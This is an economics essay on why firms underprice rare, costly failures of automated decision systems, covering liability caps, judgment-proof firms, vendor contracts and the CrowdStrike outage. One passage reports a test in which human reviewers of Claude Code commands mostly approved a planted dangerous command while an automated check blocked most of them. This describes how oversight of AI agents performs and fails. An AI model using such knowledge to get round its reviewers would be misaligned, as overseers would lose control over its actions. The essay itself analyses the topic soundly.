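# Why firms underprice the tail risks of delegating decisions to automated systems

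## What it means to underprice a rare, costly failure

A tail risk is a small chance of a loss far larger than the usual ones. Firms take on such a risk when they let software make decisions, such as approving loans or placing orders on a stock exchange. The software saves a little on every decision but very occasionally causes a huge loss. A firm underprices that risk if it acts as if the risk cost less than the expected harm to everyone a failure could hurt.

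The expected loss is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability, so a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000 a year. A firm facing this risk pays nothing in most years and $1 million in a bad one, and $10,000 is the average over very many years.

A firm learns little about that average from experience when losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few events make up most of the total. A decade of careful records may include none of those events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) warns that losses from AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, could be heavy-tailed if firms do little to control the worst cases. This is a forecast based on early signs such as wrongful-death lawsuits, because nobody yet has a long record of such losses.

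Much of the harm may also fall on people who had no part in the decision, a cost that economists call an externality. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling 2010) uses the traditional example of a polluting factory. The owner's private cost is what the factory spends on production. The social cost also includes the neighbours' medical bills and the loss of tourism. An owner who considers only the private cost produces too much. Internalizing the harm means bearing its full expected cost, and so taking it into account. Neighbours can see smoke every day and complain about it, whereas the harm from a tail risk may remain only a probability for decades.

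### A $200 million firm with a $5 billion risk

In a hypothetical example, a firm with $200 million in assets can save $10 million a year by automating a decision. Each year, the system has a 1-in-200 chance of failing and causing a $5 billion loss, nearly all of it to outsiders. A safeguard costs $6 million a year and cuts that chance to 1 in 2,000.

For society, the expected loss without the safeguard is $5 billion divided by 200, or $25 million a year. Subtracting this from the $10 million saving gives a net value of −$15 million. With the safeguard, the expected loss falls to $5 billion divided by 2,000, or $2.5 million. Subtracting this and the safeguard's $6 million cost from the saving gives a net value of +$1.5 million. Not automating has a net value of zero, so society does best if the firm automates and pays for the safeguard.

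The firm calculates its expected loss differently because it can lose only the $200 million it has. Its expected loss is $1 million a year without the safeguard ($200 million divided by 200) and $100,000 a year with it.

| Choice ($ million a year) | Saving | Cost of safeguard | Expected loss to everyone | Value to society | Expected loss to the firm | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
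| No automation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Automation, no safeguard | 10 | 0 | 25 | −15 | 1 | +9 |
| Automation with safeguard | 10 | 6 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 0.1 | +3.9 |

So the firm automates without protection. Its arithmetic is correct, and both it and society prefer automation with protection to no automation. They disagree about whether to spend the $6 million on protection, which would cut society's expected losses by $22.5 million but the firm's by only $0.9 million.

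*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of security breaches at firms that use AI, expresses the same split in a formula. If p is the probability of a breach, L the loss the firm counts, and e the damage to outsiders for each dollar of L, the expected social damage is (1 + e) × p × L. In the invented case, L is $200 million and e is 24, so the firm counts four cents of every dollar of harm. The safeguard costs $6 million and lowers the chance of failure by 0.45 percentage points, so it is worth buying if the firm stands to lose at least about $1.33 billion. The firm would therefore buy it if it counted about 27 cents of every dollar of harm, even though that is well short of the full amount.

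### Bad luck, boldness and good bets that fail

Whether a firm underpriced a risk depends on what it counted when it decided, which the outcome doesn't reliably show. Suppose 200 such firms all automate without the safeguard. On average, one of them suffers the disaster each year. That firm had bad luck, but all 200 underpriced the risk equally. Each firm has a 95% chance (0.995¹⁰) of getting through a decade without a failure, and its managers may well take the clean record as proof of good judgement.

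Now suppose all 200 firms buy the safeguard. About one failure still occurs every ten years across the group, and to the victims it looks much like a failure at a firm that skimped. But the firm that failed still made the right decision, because the decision was worth $1.5 million a year to society when the firm made it.

Underpricing a risk is different from having an appetite for risk, which is a willingness to accept large swings for their own sake or for the chance of a gain. An owner with $5 billion of her own who went without the safeguard, knowing that she would pay for everything, would be bold and perhaps foolish, but she would still have counted the full average loss of $25 million a year. The hypothetical firm has no appetite for risk. It considers only averages, and it goes without the safeguard because other people would bear most of the average loss.

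### Four gaps between private and social cost

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) starts from an ideal case in which firms are rational, fully informed and uninsured, markets work, and courts make injurers pay. Firms then take the efficient amount of care, spending on precautions until another dollar would prevent only a dollar of expected harm. Trout, who works for a company that underwrites AI risks, then lists what can prevent this result. Most of the items on the list create one of four gaps.

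The simplest way for a firm to underprice a rare failure is to leave out losses that it cannot or need not pay. A firm that causes a $5 billion loss cannot pay for it if it has far less than that, and lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. A richer firm may escape payment because a contract caps its liability, because victims cannot prove what caused their loss, or because it expects a government rescue. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models deployers that weigh only the liability they face. As that liability approaches zero, their spending on checks falls to the minimum feasible level. This result follows from the assumption that firms maximize profit, so it is a prediction about real deployers that still needs evidence.

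A second gap lies inside the firm, between its owners and the managers who decide for them. A manager who holds a post for four years has a 98% chance of leaving it before the hypothetical system fails. Trout cites the scholar John Downer, who says that people who hold a job for a few years and report to investors every quarter are hard to hold to account for very rare accidents. This gap would remain even if the firm could pay every dollar it owed.

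Firms can also misjudge the odds. People tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to exaggerate them greatly, as Trout reports from research on decision-making, and optimists think their own chances are better than average. Suppose a firm would have to pay the whole $5 billion but believes the chance of failure is a tenth of the true figure. It puts the chance at 1 in 2,000 without the safeguard and 1 in 20,000 with it. It then values unprotected automation at +$7.5 million a year and protected automation at +$3.75 million, so it leaves the safeguard out even under full liability.

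Competition is the fourth gap, and the evidence for it is the weakest. A firm that pays $6 million for a safeguard must recover it from customers, and a rival that skips the safeguard can undercut it. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, rivals' adoption of the most capable AI can lead a firm to adopt it too, even where the firm would do better with a less capable system if it stood alone. But studies of pollution control point both ways, and in the simplest models that Trout reviews, competition does not reduce care towards outsiders so long as liability works. The invented figures suggest why. If every rival had to bear the full $5 billion, each would give up $22.5 million of protection to save $6 million, so skipping the safeguard would not help any of them win customers. Competition does harm mostly where one of the other gaps is already open, by putting a firm that tries to close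 that gap alone at a disadvantage.

### What changes when software decides

A chemical plant or a bank staffed by clerks can have all four gaps. Delegating decisions to software changes the size and shape of the loss.

Speed is part of what makes automated failures costly. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites the US Securities and Exchange Commission on Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost more than $460 million to erroneous automated orders under inadequate controls. Scale and uniformity probably matter more. If 1,000 clerks each handle one case a year, with an independent 1% chance of a $1 million mistake, the firm expects ten mistakes a year and will almost never see more than thirty. If one program replaces the clerks and has a 1% yearly chance of a fault affecting every case, the expected number of mistakes is still ten, but there is a 99% chance of none and a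 1% chance of a thousand.

A firm with $200 million in assets could pay in full for ten mistakes every year, but not for a thousand at once. Expected harm is $10 million a year in both cases, but the firm's expected payment drops from $10 million to $2 million. Automation has moved four-fifths of the cost onto other people without making the average decision any worse.

The same fault can affect many firms at once. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, compare this worry to farming, where planting a single crop species raises the risk that the whole harvest fails. They doubt one popular version of the worry, that a shared algorithm makes the same person more likely to be rejected everywhere. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that when firms' errors coincide, someone wrongly rejected by one firm gains much less than they would hope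 from trying another. The size of losses depends on how much errors overlap, and the measurements of that overlap are fairly clear. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared pairs drawn from 71 language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. When both models in a pair got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against one third by chance. Errors matched more often between more accurate models.

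Buying systems from different vendors, or using one model to check another, spreads the risk less than it appears to, because different models can make the same mistakes. If one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time when their errors are independent and 5% of the time when their errors overlap completely. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give this calculation in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* and then test 15 models on real claims. With one method of reading the models' internal states, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families.

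Delegation also reduces human review. Anthropic, an AI developer, acknowledges in *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) that agents act with less human oversight and so have more opportunity to misread what a user wants. Burges Salmon's *An eye on AI in financial services*, a law firm's summary of a global survey, adds that errors become harder to detect as decision-making becomes more automated. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 55% of financial firms' AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. Catalini and colleagues expect the pressure to reduce review to grow, because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of checking the result.

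Human reviewers may have given little protection in the first place. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, used to require users to approve commands one by one, and they approved 97% of the requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor working for Anthropic slipped one plainly dangerous command into the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after seeing fifty or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic had a product to promote, but it is hard to attribute such a wide gap to either. A firm that replaces a tired reviewer with a good automated one may therefore reduce its tail risk by delegating more.

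### When a firm would price the risk correctly

Nothing above proves that real deployers underprice anything. A firm with ample assets, full liability, managers who answer for late failures and a sound estimate of the odds would buy the hypothetical safeguard. Even a poor firm might buy it if the potential victims could bargain with the firm. The safeguard spares outsiders $21.6 million a year in expected losses and costs the firm $5.1 million in expected profit, so they could pay the firm to install it and still come out well ahead. Helbling gives the conditions for such a deal, which go back to the economist Ronald Coase: well-defined property rights, low bargaining costs, and no uncertainty or hidden information. People seldom know in advance that a software failure will harm them, which rules out most such deals. Customers are better placed than strangers because they can refuse to buy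 a product they know to be dangerous.

When a firm goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout reports a model in which the motive to survive can lead a firm to take more care than is efficient when the main threat to it is a lawsuit, and less when the main threat is poor earnings. If the invented firm's future profits were worth another $200 million today, the safeguard would still be worth only $1.8 million a year to it, far short of $6 million. The result could easily reverse for smaller disasters or larger firms. Trout finds little sign that the major AI developers are judgment-proof, but many of the firms that deploy their models are much smaller.

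Visible caution doesn't show that a firm has priced the risk correctly. In *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, a firm can use less AI than it would in a world without breaches and still use more than is best for society. A better test is how a firm responds when its share of the loss rises but the risk stays the same. A firm that had been leaving out other people's losses should start to buy safeguards, while one that had counted every loss from the start has no reason to change.

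## Limited liability and losses larger than the firm can pay

The hypothetical firm counts only $200 million of a $5 billion loss, or 4%, because that is all it has. Limited liability protects its shareholders from the rest. They can lose what they invested, but they do not owe the company's debts. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) develops a general theory of how such a cap affects safety. In one of its examples, an electric utility also has $200 million and runs a nuclear plant that could cause $1 billion of harm. Such a company may build a plant that it should not build, and then invest too little in making it safe.

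### How much care a firm takes when it cannot pay

Let x be what a firm spends on care each year, p(x) the chance of a failure at that level of care, L the harm and A the firm's assets. More care makes a failure less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Society does best if the firm minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + p(x) × L

The firm's own version, which comes from Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005), replaces L with the smaller of A and L, because the firm can never pay more than it has:

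x + p(x) × min(A, L)

The last dollar spent on care reduces the probability of harm by −p′(x). Spending is socially optimal when that dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, which happens when −p′(x) × L = 1, where L is the size of the harm. A firm whose assets, A, are smaller than L stops spending when −p′(x) × A = 1, so it requires a larger fall in probability from its last dollar. Only the early dollars reduce the probability that much, so the firm spends too little on care. Firms with fewer assets spend even less, and a firm with few enough assets spends nothing.

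The safeguard in the running example was all or nothing. Suppose instead that the firm can choose how much to spend on protection, and that every $6 million a year makes a failure ten times less likely. If the firm spends x million dollars a year, the probability of a failure is p(x) = (1/200) × 10^(−x/6). The table shows what firms of different sizes would do if each could save $10 million a year by automating but risked causing $5 billion of harm.

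| Firm's assets | Spending on care ($ million a year) | Yearly chance of failure | Value to the firm ($ million a year) | Value to society ($ million a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | 0 | 1 in 200 | +9.0 | −15.0 |
| $1 billion | 1.7 | 1 in 384 | +5.7 | −4.7 |
| $2 billion | 3.5 | 1 in 768 | +3.9 | 0.0 |
| $5 billion | 5.9 | 1 in 1,919 | +1.5 | +1.5 |

A firm spends nothing until it has about $520 million. Society breaks even on automation only when the firm has about $2 billion, which is still much less than the full harm.

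The cap also distorts the decision to automate. With the best level of care, the total cost to society is $8.5 million a year, so automation is worthwhile if it saves more than that. The $200 million firm expects to lose only $1 million a year, so it will automate for any saving above that. It would therefore adopt a system that saves $2 million, which no amount of care could make worthwhile. For savings between $8.5 million and $25 million, the system is worthwhile to society only with care that this firm doesn't take.

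These results assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell finds that poor firms take better care under negligence, because proper care then frees them from liability instead of just making it less likely. The improvement is small in the running example. If the law required the original $6 million safeguard, a firm would buy it once it had $1.2 billion, compared with $1.33 billion under strict liability. Adding punitive damages to the $5 billion would not help either, because the $200 million firm's expected loss would still be $1 million a year.

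Voluntary insurance won't fix the problem either. Without the safeguard, a fair premium for full cover would be $25 million a year, and $24 million of that would pay for harm the firm could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell proves that an injurer who considers only its average losses never buys such cover when the harm exceeds its assets. Injurers who dislike risk may buy it, but not if their assets are below a certain level.

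All this applies most strongly when the victims are strangers. If a firm could harm only well-informed customers, it can earn back some of its spending on safety through higher prices, so Shavell sees much less need for rules on minimum assets or insurance.

### What owners and lenders stand to lose

Finance theory describes the cap on losses as an option, which is a right to make a trade without a duty to make it. Shareholders can pay what the company owes and keep the company, or they can hand it over to the people it owes. If a company worth $200 million caused $5 billion in losses, its shareholders would hand it over, and the victims would bear the remaining $4.8 billion.

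This right to walk away is worth an average of $24 million a year without the safeguard ($4.8 billion divided by 200) and $2.4 million with it. The safeguard prevents $22.5 million of expected harm a year, but it also reduces the value of the owners' right by $21.6 million, so they gain only $0.9 million before paying for the safeguard, the same amount that Shavell's formula gives.

Owners may prefer rare disasters to frequent accidents because their shares work like options, which become more valuable as the possible outcomes spread further apart. That is why replacing 1,000 clerks with one program cut the firm's expected payment by four-fifths while the expected harm stayed the same. Even owners with no taste for risk would choose the program.

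Lenders also lose money when a company fails, so they have some reason to object to its risks. According to an encyclopedia entry on limited liability published by FindLaw, lenders charge more when a borrower is more likely to go bankrupt, and accident victims may benefit when lenders try to reduce a company's risks. But lenders are protecting their own money. Suppose the firm borrowed $120 million of its $200 million. If lenders and victims have equal claims on what remains after the disaster, the lenders recover about $5 million. The safeguard would then save them about $0.5 million a year on average, so they might reduce the firm's yearly interest by that much if it installed the safeguard.

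If the lenders instead have first claim on the assets, they recover the whole $120 million and have no reason to ask about safeguards, while the owners have only $80 million at stake. Whatever the loan agreement says, owners and lenders together cannot lose more than $200 million, so they would not agree to pay for a $6 million safeguard. Lenders can do more good when the possible harm is only slightly larger than the company's assets, because most of the loss would then fall on owners and lenders, who have a say in how the company operates.

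### When bankruptcy makes care cheaper

Shavell's formula treats care as effort that leaves the firm's assets untouched. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, considered care that costs money. A firm that spends x on care has only A − x left to lose, so its expected cost becomes

x + p(x) × (A − x), which equals (1 − p(x)) × x + p(x) × A.

Each dollar the firm spends on care costs it less than a dollar, because if the firm fails, that dollar would have gone to the victims anyway.

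The discount can be large enough to make a firm too careful. Suppose a firm with $100 million has a 90% chance of causing $110 million of harm, and can reduce that chance to 50% by spending $50 million. The spending would prevent only $44 million of expected harm, so it would be a net loss for society. But it would still benefit the firm. If the firm does nothing, it expects to lose $90 million. If it spends the $50 million, it has a 50% chance of losing its other $50 million, for a total expected cost of $75 million. Beard shows that such firms can take too much care or too little, and that a richer firm doesn't always take more care than a poorer one.

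The discount matters very little for tail risks. In the running example, the safeguard leaves a 1-in-2,000 chance of failure, so the discount on its $6 million price averages $3,000 a year. Shavell accepts Beard's point but notes that it matters less as harm becomes less likely. Trout adds that the discount applies only to spending that makes accidents less likely, not less severe.

### The wish to stay in business

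Shavell's formula also leaves out the future profits that owners lose in a bankruptcy. The survival model that Trout reports, from Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric's *Abatement, Care, and Compliance by Firms in Financial Distress* (2017), includes them. In this model an accident may ruin the firm, or the firm may simply earn too little, and spending on safety makes the second kind of bankruptcy more likely. If V is the present value of future profits and q(x) is the chance that poor earnings bankrupt the firm, a simplified version of the owners' expected cost is

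x + p(x) × (A + V) + q(x) × V.

A firm with secure earnings needs to consider only the accident. The hypothetical firm would buy the safeguard if its future profits were worth at least $1.13 billion, because its owners would then have $1.33 billion at stake. If those profits were worth $10 billion, the owners would pay up to $45.9 million a year to prevent $22.5 million of expected harm. Such excessive care occurs only if the firm can't raise the money after the accident, which is probably uncommon because investors would usually rather put up $5 billion than lose a business worth $10 billion.

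A struggling firm may do the opposite. Suppose its future profits are worth $2 billion if it survives, and spending $6 million on the safeguard raises its chance of ordinary bankruptcy by one percentage point. That extra chance costs the owners $20 million a year on average. The safeguard is worth only $9.9 million to them, so they leave it out. Tail risks are especially easy to neglect in this way because they are so unlikely. The disaster had only a 0.5% chance of happening, so even a small increase in the chance of ordinary bankruptcy can outweigh it.

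The evidence fits the more pessimistic half of this theory. Cohn and Deryugina (2018), in *Firm-Level Financial Resources and Environmental Spills*, found that US firms had more spills when their cash flow was low that year or had recently been low. In two natural experiments, where outside events changed some firms' finances and not others', spills rose after firms lost money and fell after they gained it. Trout cites other studies in which firms with thin profit margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. But a firm short of cash might be unable to afford maintenance whatever its owners stood to lose, so these studies can't show that limited liability was the cause.

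The theory's predictions are also less clear for start-ups. Evans and Gilpatric assume that a firm's possible profits cluster around one typical figure, but they acknowledge that a firm launching a major new product may either succeed or fail, with little in between. Trout notes that in such cases a firm's care may rise and fall as its assets grow.

### How large the loss must be

Whether a firm is judgment-proof depends on the size of the loss. Trout asks whether AI developers could pay $20 billion, which is about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. On figures from 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could pay easily, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout thinks the same bill would probably bankrupt smaller developers such as Cohere, which had yearly revenue of about $100 million, and Mistral, which had about $30 million.

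OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to classify. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025 and Anthropic at about $60 billion, but OpenAI reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024. Trout thought either company might pay by raising more money, provided its investors were not scared off. Such judgements go out of date quickly. OpenAI's revenue, for example, grew from about $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024.

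A high valuation is also a poor guide to what victims could collect. Much of a young AI company's value lies in its software, its brand and the knowledge of its staff. Staff can leave, and Trout points out that California law lets them join a competitor. The disaster that makes the company liable may also destroy investors' confidence in it. A in Shavell's formula should therefore be what the firm could pay after the failure, which may be far less than it was worth the day before.

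Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, argues that no AI company could be expected to pay for harm on the scale of larger disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, or the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. This is clearly true of the pandemic, since a company worth $2 trillion would cover only an eighth of the cost even if it could pay out its entire value. Katrina is a weaker example, because Trout's figures suggest that the richest technology companies could pay $125 billion, though with difficulty.

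The judgment-proof argument therefore applies to very large firms only for catastrophic losses. For losses of a few billion dollars, it applies mainly to smaller developers and to the many deployers with far less money than Alphabet or Microsoft. A rich deployer can still behave like a poor one if a contract limits what it has to pay, because a liability cap has the same effect in the formula as a smaller A.

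### Putting the hazard in a smaller company

A rich company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by moving a dangerous activity into a small subsidiary or hiring a small contractor to do it. If the small company causes a disaster, victims can usually take only what that company owns.

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, argued that companies are most tempted to split off their hazards into separate firms when a hazard, such as a toxic chemical, causes disease many years after exposure. The potential damages are large enough to be worth avoiding, and the delay gives companies time to avoid them. They linked changes in US liability rules in the early 1970s to substantial shifts in how quickly small corporations entered risky industries, and concluded that companies splitting off their hazards could be a significant problem.

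Entry rates can't show why anyone founded a particular company, however, and later evidence is less favourable. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compared toxic releases across US states as the states changed their clean-up laws. After allowing for the possibility that pollution and the choice of law influence each other, it found that strict liability made releases less frequent and less severe. Small firms, which are partly sheltered from liability, may have moved into riskier production. But the number of small firms had not necessarily grown, and it should have if large companies were widely splitting off their hazardous operations.

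The 1998 US Supreme Court decision in *United States v. Bestfoods* provides a cleaner test. It gave some parent companies stronger protection from the cost of cleaning up their subsidiaries' toxic waste. Courts in some parts of the country had already applied the more protective standard, so the ruling changed the law only in the other regions. Akey and Appel used this difference in *The Limits of Limited Liability* and found that stronger protection for parents went with a 5% to 9% rise in toxic emissions and less investment in pollution control. The rise came mainly from subsidiaries that were less able to pay their debts and from those whose parents were at high risk of financial distress.

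This is close to an ideal test of underpricing, because the parent companies' share of the loss fell while the hazard stayed the same. Akey and Appel found no sign that production changed, which suggests that the companies took less care rather than doing more of the dangerous work. Toxic emissions are mostly a routine byproduct of manufacturing, though, and the effect on rare disasters could be larger or smaller. Trout cites Judson Boomhower's study of Texas oil and gas drillers and the work of Ringleb and Wiggins as strong evidence that limited assets lead firms to take less care.

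Hiring a contractor that can't pay is not always a good way to escape liability. *Liability and organizational choice* argues that a nearly insolvent contractor will take too little care, and that the extra accidents may cost its client more than the arrangement saves. In the running example, a firm with more than $5 billion would run the system itself, buy the safeguard and expect to pay a total of $8.5 million a year. A contractor with $200 million would skip the safeguard and might charge only $1 million a year to cover its own expected loss. But if there were more than a 31% chance that the courts would make the client pay the remaining $4.8 billion, the client would do better to keep the work in-house. A subsidiary is a more useful way to limit liability, since its parent can order it to take care whenever the risk to the parent becomes too high.

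Some companies respond to new liabilities by growing. *Growing Out of Trouble?* finds that when scientists discovered that substances companies' workers had handled could cause cancer, companies with weak finances were especially likely to buy large, unrelated businesses. Unlike hiding assets from victims, buying businesses can leave more for them to claim. These purchases fit Evans and Gilpatric's view that firms want to survive, although managers may have been protecting their own jobs as much as the owners' money.

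Many software failures become obvious within hours or days, sooner than harm from toxic chemicals usually does, so a company has less time to move assets out of reach after a failure. It can still shield those assets by setting up a subsidiary to run the system before switching it on.

### Government rescue as a second cap

Even a firm that could cover all the losses may expect the government to pay instead. Trout calls the resulting loss of care "charity hazard." A government cannot convincingly promise to let a critical industry collapse or to leave the victims of a major disaster without help, so companies can count on some support when they decide how much to spend on safety.

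Suppose a firm has $5 billion and would have to pay the full cost of the disaster, but believes the government would cover the bill with probability b. The safeguard is worth $22.5 million × (1 − b) a year to the firm. If the firm thinks a rescue is more than about 73% likely, it will leave the safeguard out. This second cap on losses mostly affects firms considered too important to fail, unlike limited liability, which mostly affects firms with too little money to cover their losses.

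A government rescue doesn't always protect a company's owners, since the government can take over the company and leave the shareholders with nothing. But if it also repays the company's lenders, they have no reason to charge a reckless borrower more, and the weak discipline they provide disappears. A rescue is probably also more likely when many firms fail together, since a government can let one bank or hospital group close more easily than a whole sector. A firm that relies on the same AI model as its competitors may therefore have less to fear from a fault in that model than from a fault in a system that only it uses.

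Governments could remove the distortion by charging firms in advance for the protection, at prices that reflect their risk, but they find this hard. Trout describes two US programmes, one that supports insurers against terrorism losses and one that covered nuclear operators for accidents beyond their own insurance. Both charged roughly flat rates, so safer policyholders did not pay less. Trout reports evidence that the terrorism programme made insurers less careful than similar programmes in other rich countries did. Concern about charity hazard eventually led the government to phase out its nuclear cover and have operators share more of one another's losses.

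## Contracts and liability rules that leave losses with others

A firm with $10 billion could pay for the whole $5 billion disaster, but it will pay only what its victims can legally recover. Let r be the share of the harm that contracts and the law let victims claim for, and s the chance that they win. If the firm has enough assets, its expected payment is

p × r × s × L

The safeguard in the running example is then worth $22.5 million × r × s a year to the firm. If victims may claim for half of their losses and have an even chance of winning, it is worth $5.6 million, so the firm won't spend $6 million on it. With these two fairly ordinary legal obstacles, a firm with $10 billion takes as little care as one with $1.25 billion.

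### How vendors limit what they owe

A typical business software contract disclaims most warranties, so the vendor doesn't promise that the software will run without errors or suit the customer's purpose. It also excludes liability for consequential losses, such as the profits a customer loses while its systems are down. It caps any remaining claims, commonly at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware quoted one such contract, which ruled out claims for lost profits and, with a few exceptions, limited other damages to the total fees due.

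In 2025 the standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic capped most liability at twelve months of fees. Both companies also promised to defend business customers against claims that the companies' services infringed intellectual property. The cybersecurity company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that its contracts generally include a similar promise. A copyright claim often depends on how the vendor built the product, which a customer can neither inspect nor change. Many hidden faults also depend on how the product was built, but vendors seldom offer such broad protection against them.

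Suppose a vendor charges the hypothetical firm $2 million a year and caps its liability at the same amount. The vendor expects to pay $10,000 ($2 million divided by 200) a year without the safeguard and $1,000 with it. It would therefore gain only $9,000 a year from a safeguard that prevents $22.5 million of expected harm.

The vendor may still be the best party to install the safeguard, because it knows the code and can protect every customer at once. A liability cap does the most damage when the deployer can also escape the loss. Suppose the vendor could install the safeguard for $1 million a year instead of $6 million. A deployer that expected to pay for the full $5 billion loss would cover that cost regardless of the cap. But the deployer with $200 million gains only $0.9 million a year from the safeguard, so neither company will pay for it, separately or together.

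Even a deployer willing to pay for more safety can't easily tell how thoroughly a vendor tests its software. A vendor with little to lose from a failure therefore has little reason to do testing that its customers can't see.

### Losses that the courts leave with the victims

Someone who never signed the contract can try to sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. But under the economic-loss rule, many courts limit such claims when the loss is purely financial. If faulty software shuts down a factory and injures a worker, the worker may be able to sue the vendor, but the café across the road usually can't sue for lost lunch sales. The rule also stops a customer from using a negligence claim to recover losses that its contract excludes.

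The rule limits liability for good reason, since one failure can disrupt thousands of businesses, each of which disrupts others, and courts would struggle to decide where liability should end. But many automated decisions cause mainly financial harm. If the rule blocked nine-tenths of the claims in the running example, even a firm with $10 billion would expect to pay only $500 million after a failure, and the safeguard would be worth $2.25 million a year to it.

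Software developers have other protections in practice. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, an essay in the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, explains that most US liability law grew up around physical harm and that lawyers have struggled to define reasonable care in software development. The essay also describes some signs that this protection is weakening, including a case over a Snapchat feature that showed users their speed and that plaintiffs linked to car crashes.

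Proof becomes harder still when software makes the decision. A bad loan decision might come from the vendor's model, the lender's data or the way the lender set up the system, and each company can blame the other. The companies usually own the records that would show the cause. A rejected applicant may not even know that software was involved, and may be unable to show that a carefully designed system would have approved the loan. If each victim loses only a few hundred dollars, few will sue unless they can sue as a group.

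### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its Falcon security software and crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Falcon runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update relied on 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20. When Falcon looked for the missing input, it read memory it should not have, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines could not restart without manual repair.

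The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion in direct losses. It expected insurance to cover only 10% to 20%, which would leave the companies with at least $4.3 billion in losses. The estimate excludes losses to smaller firms, foreign firms and the public.

Delta Air Lines was the hardest-hit US airline. *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (Stempel, 2025) reports that the outage disrupted travel for 1.4 million Delta passengers. Delta estimated that it lost $550 million and saved $50 million on fuel. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected Georgia law to limit any damages to "single-digit millions of dollars". If the lawyer is right, CrowdStrike will pay less than 2% of Delta's net loss.

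Delta Air Lines (2024) alleged in its complaint that CrowdStrike would have found the fault if it had tested the update on a single computer. Delta also alleged that CrowdStrike sent the update to everyone at once instead of in stages, and installed it on Delta's machines even though Delta had not turned on automatic updates. If these allegations are true, only CrowdStrike could have prevented the failure.

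Delta had more control over how quickly it recovered. Transportation Today's *Georgia judge dismantles most of Delta’s $500M lawsuit against CrowdStrike* (2025) notes that Delta took five days to restore its services, while American and United were almost back to normal within three. CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's ageing systems and its refusal to accept help. A customer that could recover every dollar from its vendor would have less reason to prepare for an outage, so some limit on the vendor's liability can encourage the customer to take care.

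In May 2025 Judge Kelly Lee Ellerbe of the Fulton County Superior Court in Georgia allowed much of the case to continue. Delta could pursue claims of gross negligence, a much more serious lack of care than ordinary negligence, and of computer trespass, based on the unwanted update. Stempel reports that Delta could also pursue a narrowed fraud claim about a promise not to put an unauthorized "back door" into its computers. These claims matter because courts in many US states won't enforce a liability cap against gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

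However, the judge rejected Delta's general attack on the economic-loss rule. She found that both companies were "successful, sophisticated business entities" that could have written their contract to avoid the rule, according to Transportation Today. She was deciding only whether Delta's allegations, if true, could support a claim, and did not decide whether the cap applies. When CrowdStrike reported on the quarter ending in April 2026, that was still the latest ruling, and the two sides were still gathering evidence.

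#### What the passengers could recover

Passengers had no contract with CrowdStrike, so its cap did not bind them. They sued for negligence over costs such as hotels, new flights and missed work, but the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas held in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* (2025) that the Airline Deregulation Act blocked their claims. That federal law bars states from enforcing rules related to airlines' prices, routes or services, and the court applied it to a suit against an airline's software vendor. The law does not block claims for injuries caused by the way an airline flies or maintains its aircraft, and airlines must carry insurance for those.

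The court reasoned in part that liability would lead cybersecurity vendors to charge airlines more. An economist might see that as a benefit, because a higher price would make airlines and their passengers take account of the risk. But the court was applying a law meant to keep states from influencing airline prices, and it had no authority to consider which price would produce the right amount of care.

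The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, upheld the decision in May 2026 without giving reasons. The passengers then asked the full court to review it (Chiem, 2026, *Flyers Ask Full 5th Circ. To Rehear CrowdStrike IT Outage Suit*). A separate group may have a better chance against Delta, because another federal judge let them pursue claims that the airline had wrongly refused full refunds. But a refund covers only the fare, not a hotel or a lost day's wages.

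#### What the outage cost CrowdStrike

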